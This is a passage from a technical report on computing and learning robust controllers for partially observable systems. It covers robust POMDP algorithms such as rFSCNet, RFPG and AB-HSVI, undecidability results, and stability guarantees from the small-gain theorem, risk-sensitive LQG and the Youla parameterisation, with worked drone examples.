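One such class lets the learner treat the last m observations and actions as the state. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) proves a bound for the non-robust version of this method. The bound assumes that every state can follow every other in one step with probability at least α, and that every observation has probability at least β in every state. An exact sensor violates the second condition. The number of steps required grows with (A/β)²ᵐ. For two states, two actions, two observations, α = β = 0.3 and an accuracy parameter of 0.5, the theorem requires a window of eight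 and about 8 × 10¹⁹ steps. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the approach to problems with safety constraints, again for a single unknown model rather than an uncertainty set.

A designer could apply the robust theorems to these windows, but with 10 possible observations, 4 actions and a window length of five, there are about 100 million windows, and the bounds grow in proportion. The guarantee would also often be far too pessimistic, because one unknown sensor error rate affects every window, and an (s, a)-rectangular set cannot require that rate to be the same in all of them.

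No published theorem appears to give a sample complexity for general robust POMDPs. Ahuja's result comes closest. It bounds how far the trained players are from their best replies after a finite number of games, but only when the adversary chooses just the distribution of the hidden starting state. A constant hidden parameter, such as the thrust loss of a bent blade, meets this condition if the designer includes it in the starting state.

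## Computing robust controllers for small discrete models

If a designer can specify every model in the uncertainty set, and each has finitely many states, actions and observations, a computer can calculate a controller's return instead of estimating it from runs. It can also calculate which model is worst for the controller, whereas an adversary trained by gradient steps might settle on a weak attack. The resulting guarantee has no sampling error, but it covers only the specified models, and those have to be small.

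### Why no algorithm solves the general problem

No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP whose runs have no fixed length, whether some policy has an expected return above a given threshold. This problem is therefore called *undecidable*, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003. It is undecidable even if the sensors report nothing, so that a policy is just a sequence of actions. There are infinitely many sequences, and no general rule determines when a search can stop. A robust POMDP with only one model in its set is an ordinary POMDP, so the robust problem is undecidable too.

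The problem is easier when rewards are discounted or runs have a fixed length. With discounting, a computer can approximate the best return to any accuracy, because distant rewards hardly count. With a fixed length, it can in principle compare all policies, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length. Two actions and two observations give about 10¹² histories after 20 steps. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) notes that, for fixed-length problems with several candidate models, complexity results exist only for a fully visible state and for the general case, not for the cases in between.

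### Finite-state controllers and their exact value

The usual compromise is to limit the controller's memory. A *finite-state controller* consists of

- a finite set of memory nodes, one of which is the starting node;
- an action rule δ(a | n, z), the probability of action a at node n after observation z;
- a memory rule η(n′ | n, z), the probability of moving to node n′.

A controller with nine nodes can distinguish at most nine kinds of history. Finding the best number of nodes is undecidable, so designers choose it by trial and error or a rule of thumb.

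Suppose a drone hovers over a landing pad that is clear or blocked with equal probability. The drone loses 1 point each time it looks through its camera, and each look is correct with probability 0.8. It loses 20 points for landing on a blocked pad or abandoning a clear one, and nothing for a correct decision. One possible controller keeps looking until one answer leads the other by two. It needs three nodes, one for a tie and one for each answer leading by one.

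On a known model, the pair of hidden state and memory node forms a Markov chain, in which the next pair depends only on the present one. The controller's value therefore satisfies one linear equation per pair:

V(s, n) = Σₐ δ(a | n, z) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) η(n′ | n, z) V(s′, n′) ]

Here z is the observation in state s, and the inner sum runs over s′ and n′. In the landing problem there is no discounting, and a clear pad mirrors a blocked one, so three unknowns are enough. Let v₀ be the expected remaining cost at a tie, v₊ the cost when the right answer leads by one, and v₋ the cost when the wrong answer does:

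- v₀ = 1 + 0.8 v₊ + 0.2 v₋
- v₊ = 1 + 0.2 v₀
- v₋ = 1 + 0.8 v₀ + 0.2 × 20

The solution is v₀ = 4.12. The same calculation for other rules, and for a camera that is right only 60 per cent of the time, gives:

| Rule | Memory nodes | Cost at accuracy 0.8 | Cost at accuracy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without looking | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Decide after one reading | 1 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Look until one answer leads by two | 3 | 4.1 | 10.0 |
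| Look until one answer leads by three | 5 | 5.2 | 12.7 |

If the designer knows only that the accuracy lies between 0.6 and 0.9, then of these rules, deciding after one reading does best in the worst case. The rule that is best for the nominal camera does no better than guessing in the worst case.

One can compute the worst case directly by applying the robust Bellman equation to every pair of state and node, with nature choosing the worst allowed distribution at each pair. When the set gives each probability an interval, each choice takes a few operations. Nature gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then hands out the rest, filling the costliest state to its upper limit first. Suppose three next states have costs of 10, 20 and 50 and intervals of 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, the costliest state takes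 0.1 and the middle one 0.2, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 21.

This calculation lets nature choose differently at different memory nodes, which the real machine does not allow. Galesloot and colleagues proved that the true worst-case cost is therefore never higher than the calculated one. In the landing problem the two are equal, because low accuracy is worst at every node. In the two-signal problem of Bovy and colleagues, described earlier, the best policy for a fixed model earns 66.7. When the controller remembers the signal, the calculation gives only 62.7 because nature can match its choice to the signal.

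### Robust value iteration over beliefs

*Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Osogami, 2015) extends the standard exact method for POMDPs to uncertainty sets. The method works on beliefs instead of nodes and does not limit the memory in advance.

The standard method represents each plan by an *α-vector*, which lists the plan's return from each hidden state. The plan's return from a belief b is the average of these returns weighted by b, so it is linear in b. The best return from b is the maximum over all plans, so it is convex and piecewise linear in b. In the landing problem, let b be the probability that the pad is clear. Landing now returns −20(1 − b), leaving returns −20b, and looking once before deciding returns −5. Among these three plans, looking is best when b lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

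Osogami's robust version of the Bellman equation is

V(b) = max over a of min over p of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(z) V(b′) ]

where p is nature's choice of probabilities, z runs over the observations, and b′ is the belief after a and z. Nature chooses after seeing the action, the uncertainty is changing and (s, a)-rectangular, and the set for each state and action is convex.

Osogami proved that V is still convex in b under these assumptions. The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of nature's choice and the choice of later plans. After the swap, the algorithm can find the worst probabilities separately for each hidden state, without using the belief. It then works backwards from the last step, building each step's α-vectors from those of the next. With discounting, repeated sweeps converge.

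When the accuracy can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, looking once returns −9 in the worst case and is now best only for beliefs between 0.45 and 0.55. A robust controller takes a reading in far fewer situations because the reading may be nearly useless.

The controller also needs a belief to run, and updating it with Bayes' rule requires probabilities that the designer doesn't know. Osogami uses the worst-case probabilities from the equation. After two "clear" readings, this gives a belief of 0.69 that the pad is clear, compared with 0.94 under the nominal accuracy of 0.8. If the real camera has its nominal accuracy, the controller gives the readings too little weight throughout the flight. It can't detect this because the model allows the accuracy to change at any step.

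The number of α-vectors limits the method. With A actions and Z observations, each backward step turns G vectors into as many as A × Gᶻ. Without discarding vectors that are never best, three actions and two observations turn one vector into 3, then 27, 2,187 and about 14 million in four steps. The robust version is harder, because its value function may not consist of finitely many linear pieces. Osogami's practical algorithm keeps vectors only for a chosen list of beliefs, which gives a lower bound on the robust value. If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, each update is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

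He tested the algorithm on a small maze with a good exit and a bad one, where the agent can detour to a sign that shows which is which. The sign is wrong with a nominal probability of 0.1, which nature may raise by a constant factor. The detour is worthwhile only if the sign is informative. The algorithm found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

### Pessimistic iterative planning

In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025) return to finite-state controllers to reach models with thousands of states, but use a recurrent network to find the memory structure. Their program, rFSCNet, repeats the following loop.

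1. Start with any model in the uncertainty set.
2. Compute an approximate policy for that model alone, to act as a teacher. The default teacher, *QMDP*, first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a cost Q(s, a) for each state and action. It then takes the action with the lowest average Q under the current belief.
3. Run the teacher on the model 256 times for up to 200 steps, and record every history together with the teacher's action.
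4. Train a recurrent network with a hidden state of 16 numbers to imitate the teacher from the history alone.
5. Group the network's hidden states into at most nine clusters, which become the memory nodes. Running the network once from each cluster's centre with each observation gives the next node and the action probabilities.
6. Calculate the worst-case cost of this finite-state controller over all pairs of state and node. Save the controller if it is the best so far.
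7. Solve a linear program for the model that raises the controller's cost most, and return to step 2 with that model. The program now requires the same probabilities at every memory node, so the result is an ordinary POMDP that the teacher can solve.

The network is used only to generate a candidate memory structure. The guarantee comes from step 6, where the computer evaluates the extracted controller itself, so it holds however badly the training or clustering went. If the extraction is poor, the guaranteed cost is high and the model found in step 7 is unhelpful, but the guaranteed cost is still valid.

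Other parts of the loop are heuristic. In step 7, the program adds up the effect of each probability over all memory nodes with equal weight, including nodes the controller rarely visits, so the chosen model may not be the worst one. The loop also has not been proven to converge. Each side is optimized only against the other's latest version, as in the adversarial training that cycled between two actions, and Galesloot and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium exists. They stop the loop after 50 rounds or once the guaranteed cost meets a target.

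The teacher is a further weakness, because QMDP assumes that the state will be visible after one step and so gives no value to information. Suppose the drone over the landing pad can also wait without taking a reading, for a penalty of half a point. QMDP assumes that the drone will know the pad's condition at the next step whether it waits or looks, so it gives waiting a penalty of 0.5 and looking a penalty of 1, and the drone would wait forever.

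Galesloot and colleagues tested the program on four problems. In Aircraft, an aircraft must avoid an intruder, and the probabilities that the pilot responds and that the intruder turns are known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The other three are grids with moving opponents, in which the probability of moving several cells at once instead of one lies between 0.1 and 0.4. They compared the program with sequential convex programming, a method from *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* that starts from a fixed memory structure and improves the controller's probabilities by solving a series of simpler convex problems. The table gives each method's guaranteed worst-case cost, which for rFSCNet is the median of 20 training runs.

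| Problem (states) | Lower bound | Convex programming, 3 nodes | Convex programming, 9 nodes | rFSCNet, up to 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (13,552) | 94.2 | 116.0 | 116.6 | 103.9 |
| Avoid (10,225) | 18.1 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 18.3 |
| Evade (4,261) | 31.2 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 38.0 |
| Intercept (4,802) | 17.0 | 31.6 | 101.1 | 47.8 |

The lower bound is the best worst-case cost when the state is fully visible. A controller that sees only part of the state cannot beat this bound, and the best cost it can achieve is probably somewhat higher. On Aircraft, rFSCNet closes more than half of the gap between the cost from convex programming and the bound. On Avoid, its cost is within 1.3 per cent of the bound.

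The exception is Intercept, where convex programming with three nodes does much better than the median rFSCNet run and as well as the best of the 20 runs. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the teacher is the cause, because Intercept rewards gathering information. Their results on Intercept also varied widely from run to run.

Convex programming got worse with more memory, although a larger controller can always imitate a smaller one. With 16 nodes, its cost rose to 157 on Aircraft and 147 on Evade, probably because the larger problem has more poor local optima. rFSCNet's median cost on Aircraft stayed between 102.9 and 103.8 for every size from 3 to 16 nodes, so users don't have to guess the right memory size.

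To see whether the search for bad models matters, Galesloot and colleagues also ran the loop without step 7, using either one fixed model throughout or a new random model in each round. On Aircraft and Intercept, the full loop's median cost was lower than the cost of at least three quarters of each variant's runs. On Evade, some variants did as well as the full loop or better, so ignoring the uncertainty may be good enough there. On Avoid, random models did very badly, but training on a model at the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better than the full loop, apparently because that model happened to be close to the worst case.

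### Robust finite-memory policy gradients

Pessimistic iterative planning assumes that the model can change over time, which is too cautious when a fault is constant. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the true model is one of a finite list and stays the same. In its example, a robot must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places, while a wind sometimes blows it off course. A controller with two memory nodes crosses safely in all three cases, with at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle once.

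The algorithm, RFPG, works as follows.

1. Solve a small sample of the models to choose the number of memory nodes.
2. Give every action probability and every memory probability its own adjustable number, and set them to starting values.
3. Find the worst model on the list for the current controller, and calculate the controller's return on it.
4. If that return is the best worst case so far, save the controller.
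5. Take ten gradient steps that raise the return on that model, then go back to step 3. Stop when the time runs out, and return the saved controller.

The gradient needs no sampled runs. The return solves a set of linear equations, and differentiating those equations gives the exact effect of each probability. In the landing problem, suppose the controller looks again with probability w when one answer leads by one, and always decides at a lead of two. For a camera with accuracy q, its expected cost is

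[1 + w + 20(1 − q)(1 − wq)] ÷ [1 − 2wq(1 − q)]

At w = 0.5 the cost is 4.64 if the camera's accuracy is 0.8 and 9.34 if it is 0.6. The slope of the cost in w is −0.85 for the better camera and +0.90 for the worse one, so looking more lowers the cost only with the better camera. RFPG uses the slope for the worse camera. A step of size 0.2 lowers w to 0.32 and the worst-case cost to 9.20, and further steps take w to zero, where the cost is 9. Domain randomization would average the two slopes to nearly zero, so w would hardly move.

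A step that improves the controller on the current worst model can make it worse on another, so the worst-case return may fall from one round to the next. The algorithm therefore saves the best controller it has found. It is not guaranteed to find the best possible controller, but the worst-case return it reports is exact.

Checking each model separately to find the worst one would be too slow for long lists, so RFPG uses a verification tool called PAYNT, which checks many models together. Suppose the tool has already found a model on which the controller returns −60, and 500 models remain. It calculates the lowest return nature could cause if it could choose a model separately in each state. If that return is −40, none of the 500 can be the worst, and the tool discards them all. If it is −70 and nature's choices all come from one model, that model is the worst so far. If the choices come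 from several models, the tool splits the 500 into smaller groups and checks each group. This works well when the models differ in only a few places, because most of the calculation is then common to all of them.

The experiment compared RFPG with four baselines built from existing POMDP methods. Two solve each model separately and keep the controller with the best worst-case performance. The other two merge the models into one POMDP, with each model equally likely, which amounts to maximising average performance. The baselines cannot handle long lists of models, so they received ten models drawn at random, and the draw was repeated ten times. Every method had one hour. The table shows worst-case performance on the full list relative to RFPG, so a figure below 1 means a worse controller.

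| Problem | Models | States | Best baseline | RFPG trained on ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 4,000 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | 131,000 | 737 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

On DPM, a power-management problem with more than 130,000 models, the best baseline falls 36 per cent short of RFPG. On the three problems with the most models, training on all of them also beats training on ten. The comparison slightly favours the baselines because the table shows the best of four for each problem.

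The best baseline beats RFPG by 7 per cent on Network and 10 per cent on Avoid (a different problem from the grid of the same name above). Network has 140 models, so ten chosen at random are likely to include one close to the worst. On Avoid, RFPG did better with only ten of the 1,600 models than with all of them. Avoid has the most states, which makes each evaluation and gradient step slow, so an hour may have been too short for the full set.

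Galesloot and colleagues also tried choosing a random model in each round instead of searching for the worst one. This worked almost as well on Network, but on DPM the returns were much lower and varied widely during training. Together with the table, these results suggest using exact verification when the list of models is long and bad models are rare, and random models when the list is short. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem with neural networks.

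### Turning a list of models into a hidden starting state

Gradient steps can stop at a poor controller. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives a method with a guarantee of near-optimality, also for a finite list of models, one of which applies throughout. The method adds the model's number to the hidden state, as one can with any constant unknown parameter. Choosing a model then means choosing a starting state, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary POMDP except that nature picks the starting belief.

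This helps because α-vectors do not depend on the starting belief. The computer can build them as for an ordinary POMDP, then solve a linear program for the worst starting belief and the best reply to it. Suppose there are two models and three plans:

| Plan | Return on model 1 | Return on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 7 |

If both models are equally likely, A has the highest average, 6, but it earns only 2 on model 2. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) warns of this problem with arbitrary priors. C has the best worst case of any single plan, 4. The linear program's solution picks a plan at random at the start of the run, A with probability 0.27 and C with probability 0.73, and earns 5.64 on average on either model. The worst-case belief puts 45 per cent on model 1, and under it A and C both earn 5.64 on average. Since this equals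 what the random choice guarantees, no policy built from these plans can guarantee more.

For larger problems, the algorithm AB-HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best return at each belief. It finds the worst starting belief under the lower bound, searches forward from there to tighten both bounds, and repeats until the gap between them at the worst belief is small enough. This gap limits how far the controller can be from the best one. Neither RFPG nor pessimistic iterative planning provides such a limit.

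The algorithm's running time grows quickly with the number of states and models. In the test problem RockSample, a robot must collect good rocks on a grid without knowing which ones are good. With two possible models, a version with 9 states took 12 seconds and one with 99 states took 21 minutes. With three models and 99 states, the algorithm did not finish in an hour. The second problem is how to protect an endangered bird when experts disagree about the species. With 3 states, 3 actions and 3 experts, the algorithm took 34 minutes. With a fourth state, the bounds on a return of 56 were still 29 apart after an hour.

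Computation time depends most on the number of models. On a three-by-three RockSample grid, solving the robust problem took 2 times as long as solving all the models separately when there were two models, 18 times as long with three, and 65 times as long with four. The robust controllers performed only slightly worse than controllers designed for the true model, and far better than controllers designed for the wrong one.

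Bovy and colleagues also show that any list of models can be rewritten so that the models differ only in their transitions and rewards, with a modest increase in size. The models can instead be made to differ only in their sensors and rewards, but the new state must then track the state of every model at once, so five models with 3 states each need 243 joint states.

### Robust POMDPs as games

Treating robust control as a game between agent and nature also lets us apply results from game theory. A *partially observable stochastic game* has two players who take turns to act and may each see only part of the state. Bovy and colleagues translated robust POMDPs with rewards into such games, and used the translation to prove that fixed-length problems have an optimal value. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues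 (2026) proved that robust POMDPs and these games can be translated into each other for logical requirements, such as reaching a goal or avoiding a region for ever. They consider changing, (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty in which each set is a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners.

A robust POMDP can be turned into a game by giving nature a turn after each of the agent's actions. Nature's moves are the corners of the uncertainty set, and choosing among them at random can produce every distribution in between. If a camera's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9, nature's two moves are 0.6 and 0.9, and choosing 0.6 a third of the time gives an accuracy of 0.8.

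Converting a game into a robust POMDP is harder, because in a game nature may receive an observation between the agent's move and its own, which a robust POMDP does not allow. Latha and colleagues insert an extra state before each of nature's turns. In that state, the agent has only one action and nature receives its observation. They then replace nature's turn with an uncertainty set whose corners are the outcomes of its moves.

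Known results about games therefore apply to robust POMDPs. The table covers the case in which nature sees the whole state. "Exponential" means that an algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time must grow exponentially with problem size.

| Question: can the agent guarantee the requirement ... | Avoid a region for ever, state hidden | Reach a goal, state hidden | Either one, state visible |
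|---|---|---|---|
| on every possible run? | exponential | exponential | linear time |
| with probability 1? | exponential | exponential | linear time |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | exponential | undecidable | linear time |
| with at least a given probability, such as 0.99? | undecidable | undecidable | no fast algorithm known, but probably not among the hardest problems |

A control engineer will usually want the last row, which is undecidable as soon as part of the state is hidden. A requirement similar to stability is that the machine eventually enters a region and stays there. This is undecidable even with probability 1. If nature also sees only part of the state, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for reaching a goal with probability 1.

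The translation keeps the problem small only relative to the number of corners, and interval sets can have a great many. If an action has 10 possible next states and each probability may lie between 0.05 and 0.15, the set has 252 corners. With 20 next states and probabilities between 0.025 and 0.075, it has 184,756.

### What limits the size of the problem

The largest problems in these experiments have about 13,500 states. The quadrotor from the start of the report has 16 state variables, counting position, orientation, two kinds of velocity and four motor speeds. Dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁶ states. No method in this section can handle close to that many, and better hardware would help little because each added variable multiplies the count by ten.

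A designer can instead model one part of the machine. Vertical motion alone, with 50 heights and 20 speeds, has 1,000 states. Five levels of thrust loss give five models, and a nine-node controller gives 9,000 equations for each, which a laptop solves quickly. Each added uncertain parameter multiplies the number of models, just as each added state variable multiplies the number of states. Five uncertain parameters with ten levels each make 100,000 models, which is within RFPG's range but far beyond AB-HSVI's.

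Dividing a continuous motion into cells also introduces errors. Suppose the cells are 2 centimetres wide and the drone climbs 1 centimetre per step. The usual discrete model moves it up one cell with probability 0.5. After 100 steps the real drone has climbed exactly 1 metre, while the model's drone has climbed 1 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The exact worst-case return applies to the model's drone. To extend it to the real one, the designer has to widen the uncertainty set until it covers the rounding error, which makes the controller more cautious.

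The methods therefore work best for decisions that are already discrete, such as whether to look again, land or turn back. A simpler continuous controller can carry out each decision. The discrete model represents this controller's errors as probabilities of success and failure, which the designer can measure and bound.

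## Learning controllers that are guaranteed to stay stable

A discrete model can plan when to look, land or turn back, but the continuous controller that carries out those decisions needs its own stability guarantee. If the designer can bound the model error, control theory provides a way to check whether the real loop is stable, using one number computed from the nominal model and the controller. Reinforcement learning can constrain that number during training or search only among controllers that are stable by construction.

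### From an error bound to a guarantee

The *H-infinity norm* of a stable system is the most it can amplify any disturbance, measured as the ratio of output size to input size. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the whole run. For a linear system, the norm equals the peak of the frequency response.

In the one-coordinate LQR example with gain 0.618, the state follows x′ = 0.382x + d, where d is a disturbance. A constant disturbance of 1 moves x to 1/(1 − 0.382) = 1.618. No other disturbance produces a larger ratio of the size of x to the size of d, so the norm from d to x is 1.618.

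The *small-gain theorem* treats the real machine as the nominal loop connected to an error block Δ, which takes signals from the loop and returns a disturbance. The combined system is stable if both parts are stable and the product of their norms is below 1. For example, if the product is 0.4, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to at most 0.4 after one trip around the loop and 0.16 after two, so the total, including the original disturbance, cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67.

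Now let the command strength lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1. The error block multiplies the command by at most 0.4, and the loop's norm from that disturbance back to the command is 0.618 × 1.618 = 1. The test is therefore

0.4 × 1 = 0.4 < 1

and the loop is stable for every strength in the set. It stays stable even if the strength changes at every step, because the theorem also covers errors that vary over time. It is cautious because it ignores the sign and timing of the error. Here it guarantees stability for strengths between 0 and 2, although a constant strength is safe up to 3.2.

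The theorem also applies when the state is hidden, because the estimator is then part of the loop. In the discretised version of Doyle's example, an error of 0.07 per cent in command strength causes instability, so the loop's norm must be at least about 1,400.

The bound on Δ has to come from measurements or physics. If the true error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds, and this can't be seen from the calculation.

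### Penalising bad runs exponentially

Risk-sensitive LQG replaces the average cost with

(2κ²/T) × ln E[ exp( C/(2κ²) ) ]

where C is the total cost of a run of T steps, T is very large, and κ sets how heavily bad runs count. To see the effect of the exponential, take two equally likely runs with total costs of 10 and 30. Their average is 20. The risk-sensitive total is 20.5 when 2κ² is 100 and 24.3 when it is 10.

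Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use this cost to train robust controllers. Their controller observes the whole state, and "Gaussian" in the title refers only to the noise. They rely on an older result that the controller minimizing the risk-sensitive cost is also optimal against an adversary penalized by κ² per unit of squared force. This is the game from the discussion of adversarial training, with λ = κ². The optimal controller also keeps the H-infinity norm of the map from disturbances to the state and command below κ, so by the small-gain theorem the closed loop stays stable for any error block of norm up to 1/κ. Such a block can represent errors in A and B together.

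The table gives the norm for each gain in the one-coordinate example. The safe error is the largest combined error in A and B, √(δA² + δB²), below which the loop is certain to be stable.

| κ² | Gain K | Norm | Safe error | Average cost on the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
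| 2.2 | 0.943 | 1.46 | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| Just above 2 | 1.000 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.00 |

The last gains in robustness raise the nominal cost much more than the first. Increasing robustness from 0.53 to 0.60 raises the cost by 3 per cent, and increasing it further to 0.71 raises the cost by another 20 per cent. No controller reaches a norm below 1.41.

Cui and colleagues find the optimum with two nested loops:

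1. Start from a gain K that already keeps the norm below κ.
2. Hold K fixed and find the worst disturbance policy w = Lx, starting from L = 0 and alternately computing its cost and improving it.
3. Replace K with the best reply to that disturbance, and go back to step 2.

With κ² = 4 and a starting gain of 0.618, the gain moves to 0.787, then 0.759, then 0.758. With κ² = 2.2, the same starting gain is not allowed because its norm of 1.90 exceeds the limit of 1.48, so the adversary could raise the cost without bound.

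Cui and colleagues prove that the excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, and that every gain along the way keeps the norm below κ if each update is exact. The number of steps that the inner loop needs for a given accuracy does not grow as the outer loop proceeds. Errors in the updates do not accumulate if each is below some threshold. The gains then settle in a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the size of the errors. The proof gives no value for the threshold and covers only these Newton-type updates of a linear gain. The paper leaves ordinary gradient descent for future work, so the result does not extend to PPO with a neural network.

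When A and B are unknown, the algorithm uses data from one recorded run. The run needs random commands and random disturbances of known size, so a drone's designer would have to push the drone with measured forces. Each step of the algorithm then uses a regression on the data in place of the matrices. Cui and colleagues tested this 50 times on a system with three states, recording 5,000 steps each time, and 50 times on a linear cart-pole model with 10,000 steps. The gains came close to the optimum, and the norm stayed below its limit during training.

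That limit was 10 on the cart-pole, which permits an error block of norm 0.1. But the model multiplies disturbances by 0.001 before they reach the state, so the guarantee only covers errors in A and B with a combined size of up to 0.0001. This is equivalent to an error of about half a per cent in command strength. The controller may tolerate much larger errors, but a designer should convert κ into physical units before relying on it.

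### Why LQG is harder to optimise

Gradient descent on LQR cannot stop at a poor gain because LQR has gradient dominance. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, point out that LQG lacks this property when the policy is a linear system with its own internal state:

ξ′ = Gξ + Hy, u = Fξ

One reason is that many settings describe the same controller. For example, doubling F and halving H leaves the machine's control inputs unchanged. Another is that the cost has saddle points, where the gradient is zero although better controllers exist. Take x′ = 0.9x + u + w, which is stable without control, and set F = H = 0. Changing F alone has no effect because ξ stays at zero, and changing H alone has no effect because F multiplies ξ by zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent started there never moves. With all weights and noise variances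 equal to 1, this controller has a cost of 5.3 per step, compared with 2.5 for the LQG optimum.

A history of past commands and readings removes the internal state. In the one-coordinate LQG example, substituting the filter into u = −Kx̂ gives

u(t) = −0.236 u(t−1) − 0.382 y(t−1)

This is exactly the LQG controller, with two gains and nothing left to rescale. In *A Globally Convergent Policy Gradient Method for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, Sadamoto and Nakamata (2023) prove that, in general, the best fixed gain on a long enough history performs as well as the LQG optimum, and that a simple formula turns this gain back into a controller with internal state. They argue that adding a little random noise to the commands restores gradient dominance, and that gradient descent then reaches the global optimum at a linear rate.

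Their method needs a known model and a stabilising gain to start from. A later paper with the same lead author, *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input-Output-History Representation* (2025), also assumes a known model. Its guarantee is weaker but safer to rely on. The gradient becomes nearly zero, but the resulting controller may not be optimal.

Fallah and colleagues keep the last p steps of history and prove convergence with or without a model, up to an error that shrinks geometrically as p grows. How much history a designer needs depends on how fast the filter discounts old readings. In the one-coordinate example, the filter multiplies the weight of an old reading by 0.38 at each step, so less than 1 per cent of the weight remains after five steps. In the discretised Doyle example, the factor is 0.997, so the weight takes about 1,500 steps to fall to 1 per cent.

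None of these results adds a stability margin. They help training find the LQG optimum, which in Doyle's example is the controller that fails.

### Stabilising an unknown system from data

Most policy gradient theory for partly hidden systems assumes an initial controller that already stabilises the system. The staged discounting of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, removes this requirement. Discounting by γ has the same effect on the cost as multiplying the whole state by √γ at every step. One of their test systems grows by a factor of 1.739 per step without control, so a policy that does nothing has a finite cost for any γ below 1/1.739² ≈ 0.33, and they started at γ = 0.2.

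At each discount factor γ, the algorithm shifts the gains slightly in a random direction, runs the system with that shift and with its opposite, and compares the two costs. Averaging over 40 directions gives a gradient estimate. When the estimate is small enough, the algorithm raises γ by an amount that depends on the current cost J. The current gains still stabilise the damped system for any discount factor below J/(J − q) times the present one, where q is the smallest weight in the cost matrices. With J = 10 and q = 1, γ could rise by 11 per cent. Since J is only an estimate, the algorithm doubles J and takes 80 per cent of the resulting step, which raises γ by 4.2 per cent. At that pace, γ would go from 0.2 to 1 in about 39 rounds.

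The number of runs the theorem requires grows with the square of the number of commands times the number of sensors. The theorem also assumes no noise. The training loss includes the full state, so training needs a simulator or extra sensors even though the finished controller does not. A further condition rules out near-stationary policies with unbounded loss, and Zhang and colleagues verify it only for a narrow class of systems.

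The algorithm stabilised both test systems, a three-state example over 20 runs and a linearised cart-pole over 10. Both tests were mild. In the three-state example, the second sensor reading is always −2 times the first, so the controller effectively has one sensor. The cart-pole model sets gravity to 1 metre per second squared, about a tenth of the real value, so the pole takes about three times as long to fall.

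If no memoryless policy stabilises the system, γ cannot reach 1. The designer can see this failure, unlike a wrong bound on Δ. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) allows the controller to have memory. The paper converts the problem into state feedback for an auxiliary system whose input matrix is known, then uses convex optimisation to compute a stabilising controller from recorded commands and readings. Another option is to identify only the unstable part of the system. Zhang and colleagues cite a method for partly hidden systems that needs an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of unstable modes.

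### Controllers that are stable by construction

The *Youla parameterisation* starts from a controller that stabilises the nominal model and consists of an estimator and a feedback gain. It adds a trainable part whose input is the *innovation*, the difference between the actual reading and the estimator's prediction. The trainable part's output is added to the command.

In the one-coordinate example, the machine and the estimator follow

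x′ = x + u + w,  x̂′ = x̂ + u + 0.618(y − x̂)

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels u, so neither the estimation error nor the innovation depends on the command. The trainable part's output therefore never affects its own input, and the whole system stays stable as long as that part is stable. Conversely, every linear controller that stabilises a linear system has this form, so the restriction excludes no useful linear controller.

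The argument requires an exact model. If the trainable part multiplies the innovation by 10, the loop is stable on the nominal model. But if the real commands are 10 per cent stronger, the command no longer cancels, and errors grow by about 9 per cent per step. The small-gain theorem restores the guarantee by limiting the trainable part's norm. With that 10 per cent error, the norm from the trainable part's output back to the innovation is 0.14, so any trainable part with a norm below 7 keeps the loop stable.

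Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, extend the method to nonlinear machines. They need two definitions:

- A system is *contracting* if two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge to each other exponentially fast.
- A system has a *Lipschitz bound* if changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, apart from the effect of the starting state. For a linear system, the smallest such multiple is the H-infinity norm.

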